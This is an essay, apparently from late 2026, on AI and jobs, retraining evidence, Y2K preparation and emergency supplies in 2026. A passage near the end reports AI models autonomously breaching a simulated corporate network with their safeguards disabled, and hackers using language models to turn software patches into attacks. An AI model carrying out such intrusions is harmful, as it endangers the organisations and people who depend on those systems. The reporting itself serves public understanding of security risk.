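Todd's article, which 80,000 Hours also published as *How not to lose your job to AI*, recommends learning skills that AI will make more valuable. His main example is the bank teller. Cash machines cut the average number of tellers per American branch from 21 to 13 after the mid-1990s. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and total teller employment rose for two decades. It fell only when online banking replaced much of the tellers' remaining work.

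A small model shows what decides the outcome. Suppose people still do a share $s$ of the work on a product, AI does the rest for nothing, and the price falls in line with the labour cost. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how strongly customers respond, so that a 1% price cut raises purchases by about $\varepsilon$%. If wages stay the same, the number of workers changes by a factor of

$$s^{\,1-\varepsilon}$$

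If AI takes over 60% of the work on a software project, the share left for people, $s$, is 0.4. Companies then need 37% fewer people if customers respond weakly to cheaper software ($\varepsilon$ = 0.5), but 58% more if customers respond strongly ($\varepsilon$ = 1.5), because they find so many new uses for it. With the same strong response, companies need ten times as many workers as at the start when $s$ = 0.01, all doing the last 1% of the work, but none when $s$ = 0.

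Customers would surely run out of uses for software long before that, so the tenfold figure isn't a forecast. But it shows why Todd sees an enormous difference between automating 99% of work and automating all of it. He cites a model from Epoch AI, a research group, in which average wages rise about tenfold and then collapse in the late 2030s as the last human tasks disappear. If 1% of tasks always need a person, wages in the model never stop rising. In the earlier calculation, where adding nine AI workers for every human cut wages by 54%, the AI could do everything a person could. Todd is optimistic about the years before AI reaches that point, when it produces a great deal but people are still the bottleneck.

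Even if average wages rise first, some people's wages may not. The gains go to people who can do the remaining tasks, which excludes programmers who are good only at writing code. The gains also haven't shown up yet in the base pay of young workers. Todd recognises this, so he thinks about skills instead of job titles and proposes four tests for them.

A valuable skill should be hard for AI. In 2025 that meant tasks with little training data, such as moving around a building site, and tasks where success takes years to judge, such as starting a company. It also meant work that people want a human to do, either for legal reasons or because they prefer it. The skill should become more useful as AI improves, which rules out Neapolitan tailoring, because AI can't do it or help with it. It should produce something people would buy far more of at a lower price. People don't file more tax returns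 when filing gets cheaper, but they took many more taxis once Uber made them easier to use. The skill should also take a long time to learn, because otherwise newcomers will keep pay down. Todd expects restaurants to hire more waiters as people get richer, but pay to rise faster for electricians who specialise in data centres.

These tests lead him to six groups of skills.

| Skill | Todd's reason in 2025 | How it looks in late 2026 |
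|---|---|---|
| Using AI to solve real problems | People who direct AI will get far more done | Useful, but quick for others to learn |
| Personal effectiveness, social skills, learning fast | Useful in any job | Much the same |
| Leadership, strategy and true expertise | AI is slow to learn from results that take years | Experienced workers have kept their jobs, but AI now does original research in mathematics |
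| Communication and taste | Audiences want a relationship with a real person | Little evidence either way |
| Getting things done in government | Citizens want people to make the decisions | Little evidence either way |
| Complex physical skills | Robots lag behind software | Holding up well |

He was more doubtful about coding, applied mathematics, routine writing and administration, illustration and driving. He also guessed that entry-level office jobs would suffer while the number of managers grew, and payroll data since then mostly fit this.

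### The advice that has aged badly

In June 2025, Todd wrote that AI could handle software tasks of about an hour but couldn't stay on track during longer ones. This was one of his main reasons for thinking people would keep doing messy projects. In May 2026, he told Qureshi (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AI was very good at software tasks lasting several hours, though still a long way from doing most jobs. He had warned that this kind of limit might not last. Anyone who chose a skill because AI couldn't yet handle long tasks saw that reason begin to weaken in less than a year.

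His advice on expertise has held up less well. He thought original insights and "research taste", a feel for which problems are worth attacking, would be among the hardest things to automate. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) find that language models can produce a decent and sometimes excellent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no help. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). A month before, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

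The proof also weakens Todd's argument that employers will need human experts to check AI's work. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and a computer checked all of it before anyone understood it. Most work can't be checked this way. For example, no program can confirm that an app does what a hospital wanted, and Todd told Qureshi that engineers who review AI-written code were busier and more valuable than ever. Still, a student considering a job checking AI's work should ask whether software could do it.

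Young mathematicians are the clearest case of people who followed the advice to become true experts. In March 2026, a PhD student about to graduate wrote in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* that young mathematicians should "not worry too much", but added that this advice might be out of date for later readers. By October, many were very worried. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three graduate students at MIT, had planned a small survey of their department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 replies from graduate students and postdocs.

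*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports survey responses collected before the Riemann proof. About 70% of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9% said they had become more likely. 76% expected more difficulty getting a tenured job, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents said very unhappy and 6 said very happy.

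A survey that spreads from friend to friend probably attracts worried people, and people who say they are less likely to stay may not leave. Radiology attracted plenty of applicants even while students were telling researchers that AI put them off. The mathematicians have better grounds for worry, though, because AI was already doing their main task when they answered, while the students who avoided radiology were responding to a forecast.

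Their replies also show a difficulty with Todd's first recommendation, learning to use AI. According to DeepTech, more than 60% pay for AI subscriptions themselves, and about 17% spend $200 a month on the top version of ChatGPT. Many of them dislike using AI for research but pay because they fear falling behind in the race to publish. Todd says anyone can learn to use these tools at work or in a side project, so the skill fails his own test of being hard for others to acquire. When most competitors have the same tools, using them helps a person keep up but not get ahead. The student may still do well by combining them with rarer knowledge, such as how a hospital or a building firm works.

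The leadership skills on the list are harder to get. People usually learn management and judgement in junior jobs, which have become scarce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that experienced workers have done best in occupations that depend on knowledge acquired through practice, which a 22-year-old doesn't yet have. Todd saw this problem and suggests small, growing companies, where beginners get responsibility sooner, or a project of one's own. That is sensible for people who can afford it, but small, growing companies have far fewer openings than large firms used to have for graduates.

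His recommendation of physical skills and his general advice have held up best. He told people to avoid long training, because AI's effects are hard to predict, and to try to stay a step or two ahead of automation instead of looking for a permanently safe job. The 2026 version, in 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, still predicts that wages will rise before they fall.

### Retraining later

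If the student can easily retrain after AI takes their job, they can finish the degree and wait for more news. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied the main American programme that pays for such training, under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act and an earlier law. It matched each of about 108,000 trainees from 2012 to 2023 with a similar person who had worked in an occupation with similar AI exposure but received only help finding a job.

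The matching accounts for the fact that people often sign up for training just after their earnings have dropped. Earnings tend to recover anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes any course look good. After the course, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, roughly 15% of what the average trainee had earned before. Those who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained less, about $1,040. In a revised version that runs to 2024, Hyman and colleagues put the gain at about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–24, mostly because people moved into less exposed work.

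These numbers are encouraging, but the sample leaves out many people for whom training might have failed. It includes only people who had earnings in every quarter studied, so it omits anyone who took a course and then found no job. It follows people for only three quarters afterwards. It also excludes nearly four in five courses, because most local offices didn't record occupations. And caseworkers decide who gets training, so they may have picked people who would have done well anyway.

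A randomised trial for the Labor Department had avoided that last problem. People who were offered money for training as well as personal help from staff earned no more over the next 30 months than people who got only the help. The offer didn't greatly increase the number who trained, since many of the others found courses elsewhere, and some trainees spent much of the 30 months in class. Still, the result is a reason to treat the gains in the matched study as an upper estimate.

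Google DeepMind's *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) also examines the federal programme, using over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023. Participants rarely moved into work that was less exposed to automation, and many went back to their old field. Part of the rise in their pay may have been a recovery that would have happened without the training. This paper measures how routine a job is, while Hyman and colleagues measure what AI could do in it, so both results can be right even where they differ. The trainees also had little in common with a computer science student. Among those from exposed jobs, customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were the most common, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

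Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition, provides better evidence about cause and effect. Groups of workers petitioned the Labor Department, which assigned each case to an investigator, and some investigators approved many more petitions than others. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Hyman used the chance assignment of investigators to compare about 300,000 workers. Those whose petitions succeeded earned around $50,000 more in total over ten years, partly because more of them were in work. Their advantage in annual earnings shrank each year and was gone by the end of the decade. Retraining therefore brought a large but temporary benefit, and a course may not be able to offer more than that while AI keeps changing jobs.

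### What the programmes supplied

Trade Adjustment Assistance paid workers' tuition and gave them a weekly income after ordinary unemployment insurance ran out, for up to two and a half years in all if they stayed in training. It also helped with the cost of looking for work elsewhere and moving there. The newer programme gives less help with living costs, but it pays for the course, and caseworkers advise people on what to study and help them find a job.

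Someone who retrains alone has to cover all of this. Suppose a worker gives up a $40,000 job for a one-year course that costs $5,000, and then earns $5,880 a year more (the gain of $1,470 a quarter). They would need nearly eight years to recover the $45,000. If they had already lost the job and would have been out of work for half the year anyway, they would need a little over four years to break even. The household with $66,300 in savings could live on it for 17 months at its usual spending, so its savings would run out before the end of a two-year course.

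Relying on a programme that doesn't exist yet is also risky. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse in July 2022, and it never covered people who lost their jobs to software. Workers can't arrange a weekly income for themselves in the middle of a mass layoff, and private insurers would face too many claims at once.

Waiting works best for someone who loses a job while others keep theirs. In the matched study, most of the gains came in years when employers badly needed staff. Hyman and colleagues think a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations suggested instead that programmes help more when jobs are scarce, so the question is open. Either way, if AI displaced hundreds of thousands of programmers in the same two years, they would be competing for the same apprenticeships, and training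 colleges can't add workshops and instructors quickly.

### The student's three choices

The student can finish the degree as planned, leave now to become an electrician, or finish the degree while spending a few hours a week building things with AI. The table compares the student's earnings from 2027 to 2036, minus tuition, under each option. It assumes the degree takes three more semesters at $6,000 each, after which the student earns $80,000 a year in a graduate job. It also assumes an electrician's apprenticeship takes five years and pays an average of $45,000 a year, followed by $62,000 a year, about the American median. If AI progresses slowly, all these jobs last. If it progresses fast, graduate programming jobs disappear at the start of 2030, and the graduate begins the apprenticeship then.

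| Choice | Slow AI progress | Fast AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the degree, then search for six months | $622,000 | $411,000 |
| Leave now for the apprenticeship | $535,000 | $535,000 |
| Finish, practise with AI ($3,600) and find work at once | $658,000 | $447,000 |

Leaving for the trade costs the student $87,000 if AI is slow and gains them $124,000 if it is fast. On money alone, they should leave only if they think the fast case is more than 41% likely. If practice with AI saved them the six-month search, that threshold would rise to 58%. Nobody has measured whether practice shortens the search, but even a $200-a-month subscription would pay for itself if it shortened the search by two or three weeks, and cheaper subscriptions cost a tenth as much. If practice doesn't help, the student loses the $3,600 spent on the subscription and the evenings spent practicing.

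The answer depends a good deal on other assumptions. If the student's pay reached the 2024 median for American software developers, about $133,000, for the last three years of the slow case, finishing the degree without the AI practice would be better unless the fast case were at least 66% likely. If the graduate had to wait two years without pay for an apprenticeship in 2030 because so many others wanted one, leaving would be better whenever the fast case were more than 26% likely. The table also leaves out competition from robots, which would reduce the advantage of leaving, and a possible boom in data centres, which would increase it by raising electricians' pay.

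Todd's view in 2026 is similar. He told Qureshi that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because office jobs still pay so much more that it might be a long time before the trades catch up. Such a student should look for office work that involves more people, mess and management. For someone already undecided between college and a trade, he thinks the case for the trade is stronger than it used to be.

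Finishing the degree and learning to work with AI is the best of the three options for most students who are more than halfway through a computing degree and can afford the rest, unless they are confident that graduate jobs will vanish within about three years. A student who dislikes programming, or who would have to borrow heavily, has much less to lose by leaving. Either way, small steps can keep the other path open. Through a summer job with an electrical contractor, a student can find out whether they like the work and who might hire them later. Graduating a semester early, if the university allows it, saves $6,000 in tuition and brings forward half a year of pay.

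The student cannot change how many beginners employers hire. Software companies will still need experienced engineers in 2035 unless AI has replaced them too, and those engineers must first gain experience as beginners. But a company that trains a beginner bears the cost, while a rival can hire the same person three years later, so each firm would rather leave the training to others. American hospitals have the same incentive with young doctors, and the federal government pays them billions of dollars a year to train residents. The government could subsidise first jobs in occupations exposed to AI in a similar way. Universities could also change how they judge people. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematics departments to hire on talks, discussion, oral examination and mentoring as well as published papers, now that a machine can write the papers.

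## Households and institutions before the year 2000 computer problem

In the late 1990s, people worried about the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, knew when to expect trouble because it depended on the calendar. A student choosing a degree now has to guess when AI will change the job market. Governments, companies and millions of households prepared for Y2K, and almost nothing went badly wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether the preparation was necessary.

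### The fault

From the 1950s to the early 1990s, programmers often wrote years with two digits, because computer memory was expensive and few expected their programs to last until 2000. The year 2000 would be stored as 00, which a program could easily treat as 1900. In 1999, a pension office's computer would subtract 40 from 99 and find that someone born in 1940 was 59. A year later it would subtract 40 from 0 and get an age of −40. It might then stop the person's pension, print a nonsensical letter or crash.

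Machinery could contain the same fault. A Commerce Department report, *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), describes chips that measure the flow through a pump or the interval between trains by subtracting one clock reading from another. If the year changed between the two readings, the calculated interval could be negative or enormous, and the device might fail. A device that was off at midnight might work normally afterwards. Engineers often had to test equipment to find out whether it would fail.

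People knew when the problem would occur but not how serious its effects would be. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, they had lowered that prediction to 0.001% after tests, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Among economists, Brown and Campbell expected a brief effect on American growth at most, while Edward Yardeni of Deutsche Bank forecast a worldwide recession.

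### What institutions did and spent

Finding the fault took much more work than correcting it. The railway Union Pacific had 7,000 programs containing 12 million lines of code, and estimated that converting them would take 100 people one year. Programmers could rewrite every date with four-digit years or use a shortcut called windowing. A program using windowing might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, which only postpones the fault until 2030. Testing took up to half the budget, because a correction could easily introduce a new error. Some experts found that 5–10% of repaired software was still defective after extensive checks.

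Organisations also had to make sure their systems still worked together. Banks ran joint tests across 34 payment systems and 500 financial institutions. In case they had missed a fault, companies made plans to operate manually and kept extra staff on duty over the New Year. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had about 800 people working and was in direct contact with emergency managers in all 50 states.

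Brown and Campbell estimated that American companies, nonprofits and governments spent about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001, with a possible range of $50 billion to $150 billion. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion of this. The national total comes to $365 per resident, or $1,460 for a family of four, who paid it through taxes, prices and lower returns on investments. Worldwide estimates go up to $500 billion. All these figures are rough, because companies could not easily separate repairs from upgrades they would have bought anyway.

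The American central bank prepared for public fear as well as for faulty computers. The Federal Reserve (1999) had ordered 11 billion banknotes worth $267 billion the year before, partly in case people wanted more cash. It expected to have well over $200 billion in its vaults by the end of 1999. That was more than all the dollars circulating inside the country, and enough to give each American household about $1,900. The order was about two billion notes larger than the next year's, but this protection was cheap, since the extra notes cost about $100 million at the 2000 price of roughly 5 cents each.

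Lambert and Stanton report in *Opportunities and Challenges of the U.S. Dollar as an Increasingly Global Currency* that cash in circulation rose by 22% in the year to December 1999, to $601 billion. Growth at the usual 8% would have brought it to about $532 billion, so people and banks around the world were holding roughly $70 billion more than normal. Most of the excess had returned to the Federal Reserve by the end of March 2000.

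### What households did

The American Red Cross told people to prepare as they would for a bad storm. *The Red Cross Y2K Checklist* (1999) recommends food, water and medicine for several days to a week. It also suggests asking manufacturers whether alarms, thermostats and electronic locks would still work. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K* (1999) lists Red Cross suggestions that include some extra cash and a petrol tank more than half full. FEMA recommended a kit that would last a few days, as it did for every kind of disaster.

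Gallup (1999) asked Americans about their fears and plans several times in the year before the changeover:

| Share of Americans who | December 1998 | March 1999 | August 1999 | December 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| Expected major problems for themselves | 14% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Had stockpiled food and water, or planned to | 26% | 39% | 36% | 42% |
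| Had withdrawn a large amount of cash, or planned to | 31% | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| Had bought a generator or wood stove, or planned to | 17% | 24% | 14% | 12% |

People became much less worried during the year, but more of them planned to store food and water as the deadline approached and they heard more about the subject. In a December poll of 515 people in the Chicago area, many expected no computer trouble but wanted supplies in case their neighbours emptied the supermarkets (Los Angeles Times, *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes*, 1999). Cash carried the same risk, since enough frightened customers could cause the shortage they feared by withdrawing it. The Federal Reserve could print more notes, but nobody could produce extra tinned food as cheaply or quickly.

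The table probably exaggerates how many people prepared, because Gallup read out a list of precautions. When Gallup asked people in December 1999 to name their own plans, 20% mentioned food, 20% water and 4% a generator or heater, and about half planned to do nothing. Half of those who heard the list said they would avoid flying, compared with 1% of those who answered in their own words, but most of the first group had probably never intended to fly around New Year. In a later YouGov poll, 7% of Americans aged 30 and over remembered their family stockpiling supplies, though some had been small children in 1999 and others may have forgotten small purchases.

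Official spending estimates exclude households. If between 20% and 42% of the roughly 105 million households had each spent $100 on supplies, the total would have been $2–4 billion, a few per cent of what institutions spent. Some people did much more. Surveys by Scripps Howard and Ohio University, which the Deseret News reported on 2 January 2000, found that millions had bought food, withdrawn unusually large sums or installed generators, and that a few had moved to the countryside to live without mains electricity.

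### What failed

Hundreds of computers went wrong, but most of the faults were small and quickly fixed. A bank's error delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by one day. Some shops charged customers twice because they hadn't installed a free update to their credit card software. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a military satellite system failed at its ground station. Seven nuclear power plants had minor faults outside their safety systems. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and dispatched officers manually until 19 January.

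Some of the trouble came from the repairs. A Florida county sent water bills with the wrong data after changes meant to prevent the fault, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late. A chain of 38 clothing stores went bankrupt after spending $10 million on new tills and other equipment, although slow sales had also hurt it.

The Senate committee took these cases from news services and other sources that it considered reliable, without checking each one. The list is incomplete, since a company gains nothing by announcing that its computers failed. On an official international website, 32 countries reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had described many there. But organisations can hide a wrong invoice much more easily than a citywide power cut, so the unreported failures can't have been very serious.

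### Whether the repairs were excessive

The economist John Quiggin argued before the changeover that most of the money was being wasted, and made the full case in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). He points to Italy, where the official committee on the problem first met in February 1999 and work covered only the most important systems. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Neither country had serious trouble, nor did the many schools and small firms that had made no repairs. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for something to break and then fixed it.

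He also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Many programs had already begun to process dates in 2000, and the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to happen in 1999, which would leave about twice as many for 2000. As nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. That estimate is reasonable but very uncertain. Even if the expected number of critical failures was one in 1999 and two in 2000, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in 1999. Some failures, particularly in machinery, also could not happen until midnight on 31 December.

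Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy and the small firms benefited from other people's work. The Conversation points out that software companies sent corrected versions to customers worldwide, which protected many who had done nothing. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations backing, found that late starters also paid much less. Repairing a line of code on a large business computer cost $1–2 in 1996, but automatic tools later cut this to a few cents. Meanwhile, engineers in the countries that started early had tested power stations, lifts and telephone exchanges, and found serious risks in only a few situations.

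Quiggin has a good answer to part of this. He argues that Italy couldn't have benefited much from inspections in America if engineers had to inspect every device separately, and if Italy could benefit, he asks why Australia didn't wait too. Australia could have waited with some of its systems, but somebody had to pay for the first tools and tests, and the countries that relied most on computers had the most to lose if the others were slow.

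Critics and defenders of the year 2000 repairs disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts in *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, that the repairs were important and successful in large organisations with critical systems, but he objects to the precautions taken everywhere else. He sat on the board of a government body that mostly published reports, and its official instructions included checking the microwave ovens. One reader replied that he had worked on software for medical laboratories and had found faults that would have affected tests for millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil, so the laboratories couldn't have caught up the following week.

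Managers had a personal reason to do too much. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit if nothing broke and a lot of blame if something did, while one who recommended repairing everything could always say the repairs had worked. American companies also feared lawsuits. But a private firm could also have a reason to do too little. Brown and Campbell point out that a telephone company considering only its own costs would ignore the losses of everyone who couldn't make a call. And waiting to fix systems until they fail works only if few fail at once, because otherwise there aren't enough programmers.

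### The preparedness paradox

The dispute has lasted because successful preparation prevents the harm and so looks unnecessary afterwards, which is known as the preparedness paradox. People should have expected a quiet New Year both if the repairs had worked and if the danger had never existed.

A calculation shows how little a quiet New Year proves. Suppose someone in 1999 thinks there is a 50% chance that computers would cause a disaster without repairs, and that the repairs have a 95% chance of preventing it. If nothing then happens, the probability that the danger was real becomes

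$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 49\%$$

Someone who thinks it 50% likely that the danger was real should hardly change their mind after a quiet New Year in a country that made repairs. A quiet New Year in a country that made none would be much stronger evidence. If a real danger would have left such a country only a 20% chance of a quiet New Year, then a quiet one there lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 17%. But if they think it 60% likely that imported software had protected the country anyway, the probability falls only to 40%. The argument about Italy is largely about how likely it is that imported software protected it.

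Engineers could have gathered better evidence by keeping unrepaired copies of old systems, setting their clocks forward and recording what broke and how long it took to fix. Organisations could also have chosen some unimportant systems at random and left them unrepaired. Ford's tests found no problems in how its cars would run, while tests at some power plants found errors that could have forced a shutdown. But Quiggin could find no serious official comparison of costs and benefits afterwards. Australia's official account of a programme that may have cost A$12 billion was 17 pages long. The committee and the Cooperation Center both judged the effort a success, but they were assessing their own work, and Quiggin was also assessing his own prediction.

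The $100 billion that Americans spent was about 1% of a year's national output. To be worth that much, the work had to prevent something like a 20% chance of a severe recession that cut a year's output by 5%. The programme as a whole may not have been worth its cost, even counting side benefits such as newer computers and the first complete lists of what many organisations owned. Repairs to payments, payrolls, benefits and power plants very probably were worth it, because failures there would have spread and these repairs made up only part of the cost. Checking office equipment and small firms' computers was mostly not worth it. Still, the experts lowered their estimate for embedded chips only late in 1999, when owners had already paid for most of the checks.

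### What a household's supplies would have been worth without the repairs

If nobody had repaired anything, the most likely disasters would have been financial. The International Y2K Cooperation Center is confident that many financial and business systems would have stopped completely. It is less worried about electricity and telephones, where a "failure" often meant that managers got incorrect information while the service continued. A family whose employer couldn't run its payroll would have needed cash for the rent and paper records of its bank balance, while a week's stored food would have saved it only a week's grocery bill.

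As the date approached, people shifted their preparations away from cash and towards food and water. The share who had obtained confirmation of their bank balance, or planned to, fell from 65% to 48% during the year. This made sense because banks were among the best-prepared organisations in the country, but it would have been a serious mistake if the banks had not repaired their systems. Even then, households could not all have protected themselves by withdrawing cash unless the Federal Reserve had printed enough of it.

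Suppose a household spent $100 on a week's food and water and later used all but $30 worth. If the supplies would have been worth $1,000 in a power or water failure lasting several days, any chance of such a failure above 3% made them worth buying. Many households could justify them without expecting any Y2K failures, since a winter storm could also cut off the power. A $500 generator that brought another $2,000 of benefit was worth buying only if the chance of needing it was above 25%. Some people avoided the expense by returning their generators to the shop in January, when FEMA (2000) was advising everyone to keep their supplies for the next storm and give surplus food to food banks.

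If failures had lasted months, a week's supplies would have given people a week to find help, but wouldn't have got a medical laboratory or a payroll office running again.

### What transfers to AGI

The known date helped households and institutions prepare. Households could wait until December 1999 to buy supplies, when forecasts had improved, and managers could not postpone the deadline. AGI has no known date, so people who stock up early may have to replace food and batteries for years, and those who wait for a clear signal may find that shops have sold out.

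Programmers also understood the fault and knew how to repair it. They could set a computer's clock to 2000 and check whether it gave the right answer. Nobody can test an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and researchers have no proven method of making a very capable system do what people intend. Fixing date errors after they appeared worked well for small firms because the errors were mostly reversible, but that would be a terrible policy for an AI that could escape human control.

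The incentives are also worse with AI. Two-digit years had once saved companies money on computer memory, but by the late 1990s a bank that ignored the date fault would have suffered along with its customers. AI companies can earn a great deal by moving quickly, while much of the risk falls on other people. Hackers who use AI can also change their methods when someone blocks them, whereas the date fault did not adapt to attempts to fix it.

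Some of the institutional methods used for Y2K could still be useful, especially against cyberattacks, because software owners can often repair a flaw once they know about it. In 1998, Congress encouraged companies to share solutions by limiting their legal liability for what they disclosed in good faith about their Y2K problems. A similar law could encourage AI companies and utilities to publish their near misses, so the public could see which attacks had nearly succeeded and what had stopped them. These records would also reduce the preparedness paradox, in which people could mistake the success of AI safety work for evidence that there had been nothing to fear.

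## Emergency supplies at home in autumn 2026

In October 2026, British officials recommended keeping bottled water, tinned food, cash and a battery radio, supplies similar to those Americans had gathered to prepare for the year 2000. But in 2026 nobody knew the date on which something might fail, and ministers contradicted their own announcement about what the danger was.

### October to December 2026

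On 22 October, the British government began "Be Ready", a three-year campaign to ask households to be able to manage for three days without services such as power, water or the internet. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026), gives severe weather as the main example, citing the previous winter's storms and the summer's wildfires, and doesn't mention AI or cyberattacks. The government had been publishing much of the same advice since May 2024. France, Ireland and the Netherlands also tell people to prepare for three days.

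Ministers did talk about AI. The day before the launch, news broke of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that helps run about 70% of the world's websites. AI had found the flaws, according to Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026). Website owners took services offline to repair them while hackers made millions of attempts to break in. Reuters' *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (2026) reports that the government argued the incident showed why the campaign was important. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting expected more such incidents as AI made it easier to get round ordinary defences. He also cited hostile states, organised crime and climate change, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave storms as an example.

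Three weeks later, a run of American outages began. Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world on 11 or 12 November. On the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. On the 16th, customers of JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Capital One and other banks had trouble accessing their money. The next day, faults hit Apple, the hotel chain Marriott and a network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages.

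On the evening of the 16th, a Fox News host asked Vice President JD Vance whether Americans should be "prepping for something" (Ray, 2026, *JD Vance Dismisses Fears of Impending Crisis After Tech Outages*). Vance replied that friends had asked him whether to build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and that his answer was no. He said he saw no crisis coming, but added that "you have to be prepared for everything."

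It makes sense for a household to keep some food and water even if it doesn't see a crisis coming, though Vance was right about the bunker. FEMA was already recommending a few days' supplies in 1999. *JD Vance says Americans don't need to stock up* (John, 2026) points out that Germany recommends ten days' worth and Japan at least three. The Pentagon is planning for every major base in the continental United States to run its essential operations unaided for at least 90 days.

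Many Americans seem to have ignored Vance. Mukunda (2026), in *Americans are better preppers than their government*, writes that Walmart, Costco and other retailers were reporting higher sales of propane tanks, canned food and other goods. He gives no figures, and Americans buy more canned food before Thanksgiving anyway, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from fear.

On 21 November, the *New York Times* journalist Ron Lieber published an emergency plan for AI-related disasters. According to *AI 'prepping' for the medium term* (Madhavapeddy, 2026), the plan covers how the Liebers would manage at home in Brooklyn for a week with the country's infrastructure shut down. Friends and relatives forwarded the article to John Palfrey of the MacArthur Foundation, who bought a battery pack and argued in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* (2026) that the public should set limits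 on AI companies.

In early December, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, suggested on BBC radio that people open a second bank account in case a cyberattack cut them off from the first. Hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which took down online services for pensions and benefits (Woollacott (2026), *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*). The head of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, had given the same advice by early November. The regulator said October had the second-highest monthly number of cyber incidents in five years.

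### How far AI was to blame

American officials found no evidence that the November outages were connected or that hackers had caused them. The FAA has explained its outage in the most detail. In Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, the agency says about 1,000 connection attempts hit its network every four to five seconds, disrupting radar feeds and radio at 17 of its 22 main control centres. The attempts came from sites in Texas and Arkansas, and a contractor had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. All 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The investigation hasn't finished, but nothing in the FAA's account involves AI.

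Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and ruled out AI as the cause. Apple blamed a faulty update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The NSA's failure has a clearer connection to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did "not come back up" when staff repaired them after the PHP warning (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

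Bank executives reportedly gave Congress a similar explanation. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* story in which the executives and NSA officials blame updates meant to keep out AI-assisted hackers. The headline overstates AI's role, because in this story people broke the systems by rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. JPMorgan Chase's public explanation could still be compatible with the story, since a rushed update can contain a bug.

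Organisations hurry to install software repairs because a repair can also help hackers. A hacker who compares the old code with the new can work out the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. The faster hackers get, the less time everyone else has to test a repair before installing it.

AI that helps hackers can cause more outages even if no attack succeeds, because it can give companies a reason to install security updates without testing them first. Suppose an untested update has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs a company £1 million, an expected loss of £50,000. Five days of testing would cut that chance to 1%, but during those days the company would be exposed to a break-in that would cost £10 million. If the chance of a break-in is 0.05% a day, the total expected loss with testing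 is £35,000, so the company should test. If AI helps hackers raise the chance to 0.5% a day, the expected loss with testing is £260,000, so the company should install the update at once despite the higher risk of an outage.

Attacks are also getting easier. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

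A real attacker would face more obstacles. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. Breaking into a company is also not enough to cut off a town's water, because engineers can disconnect computers and run some equipment by hand. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, operators restored it within about six hours by going to substations and closing the switches themselves. By contrast, Superstorm Sandy left parts of New York without power for weeks in 2012.

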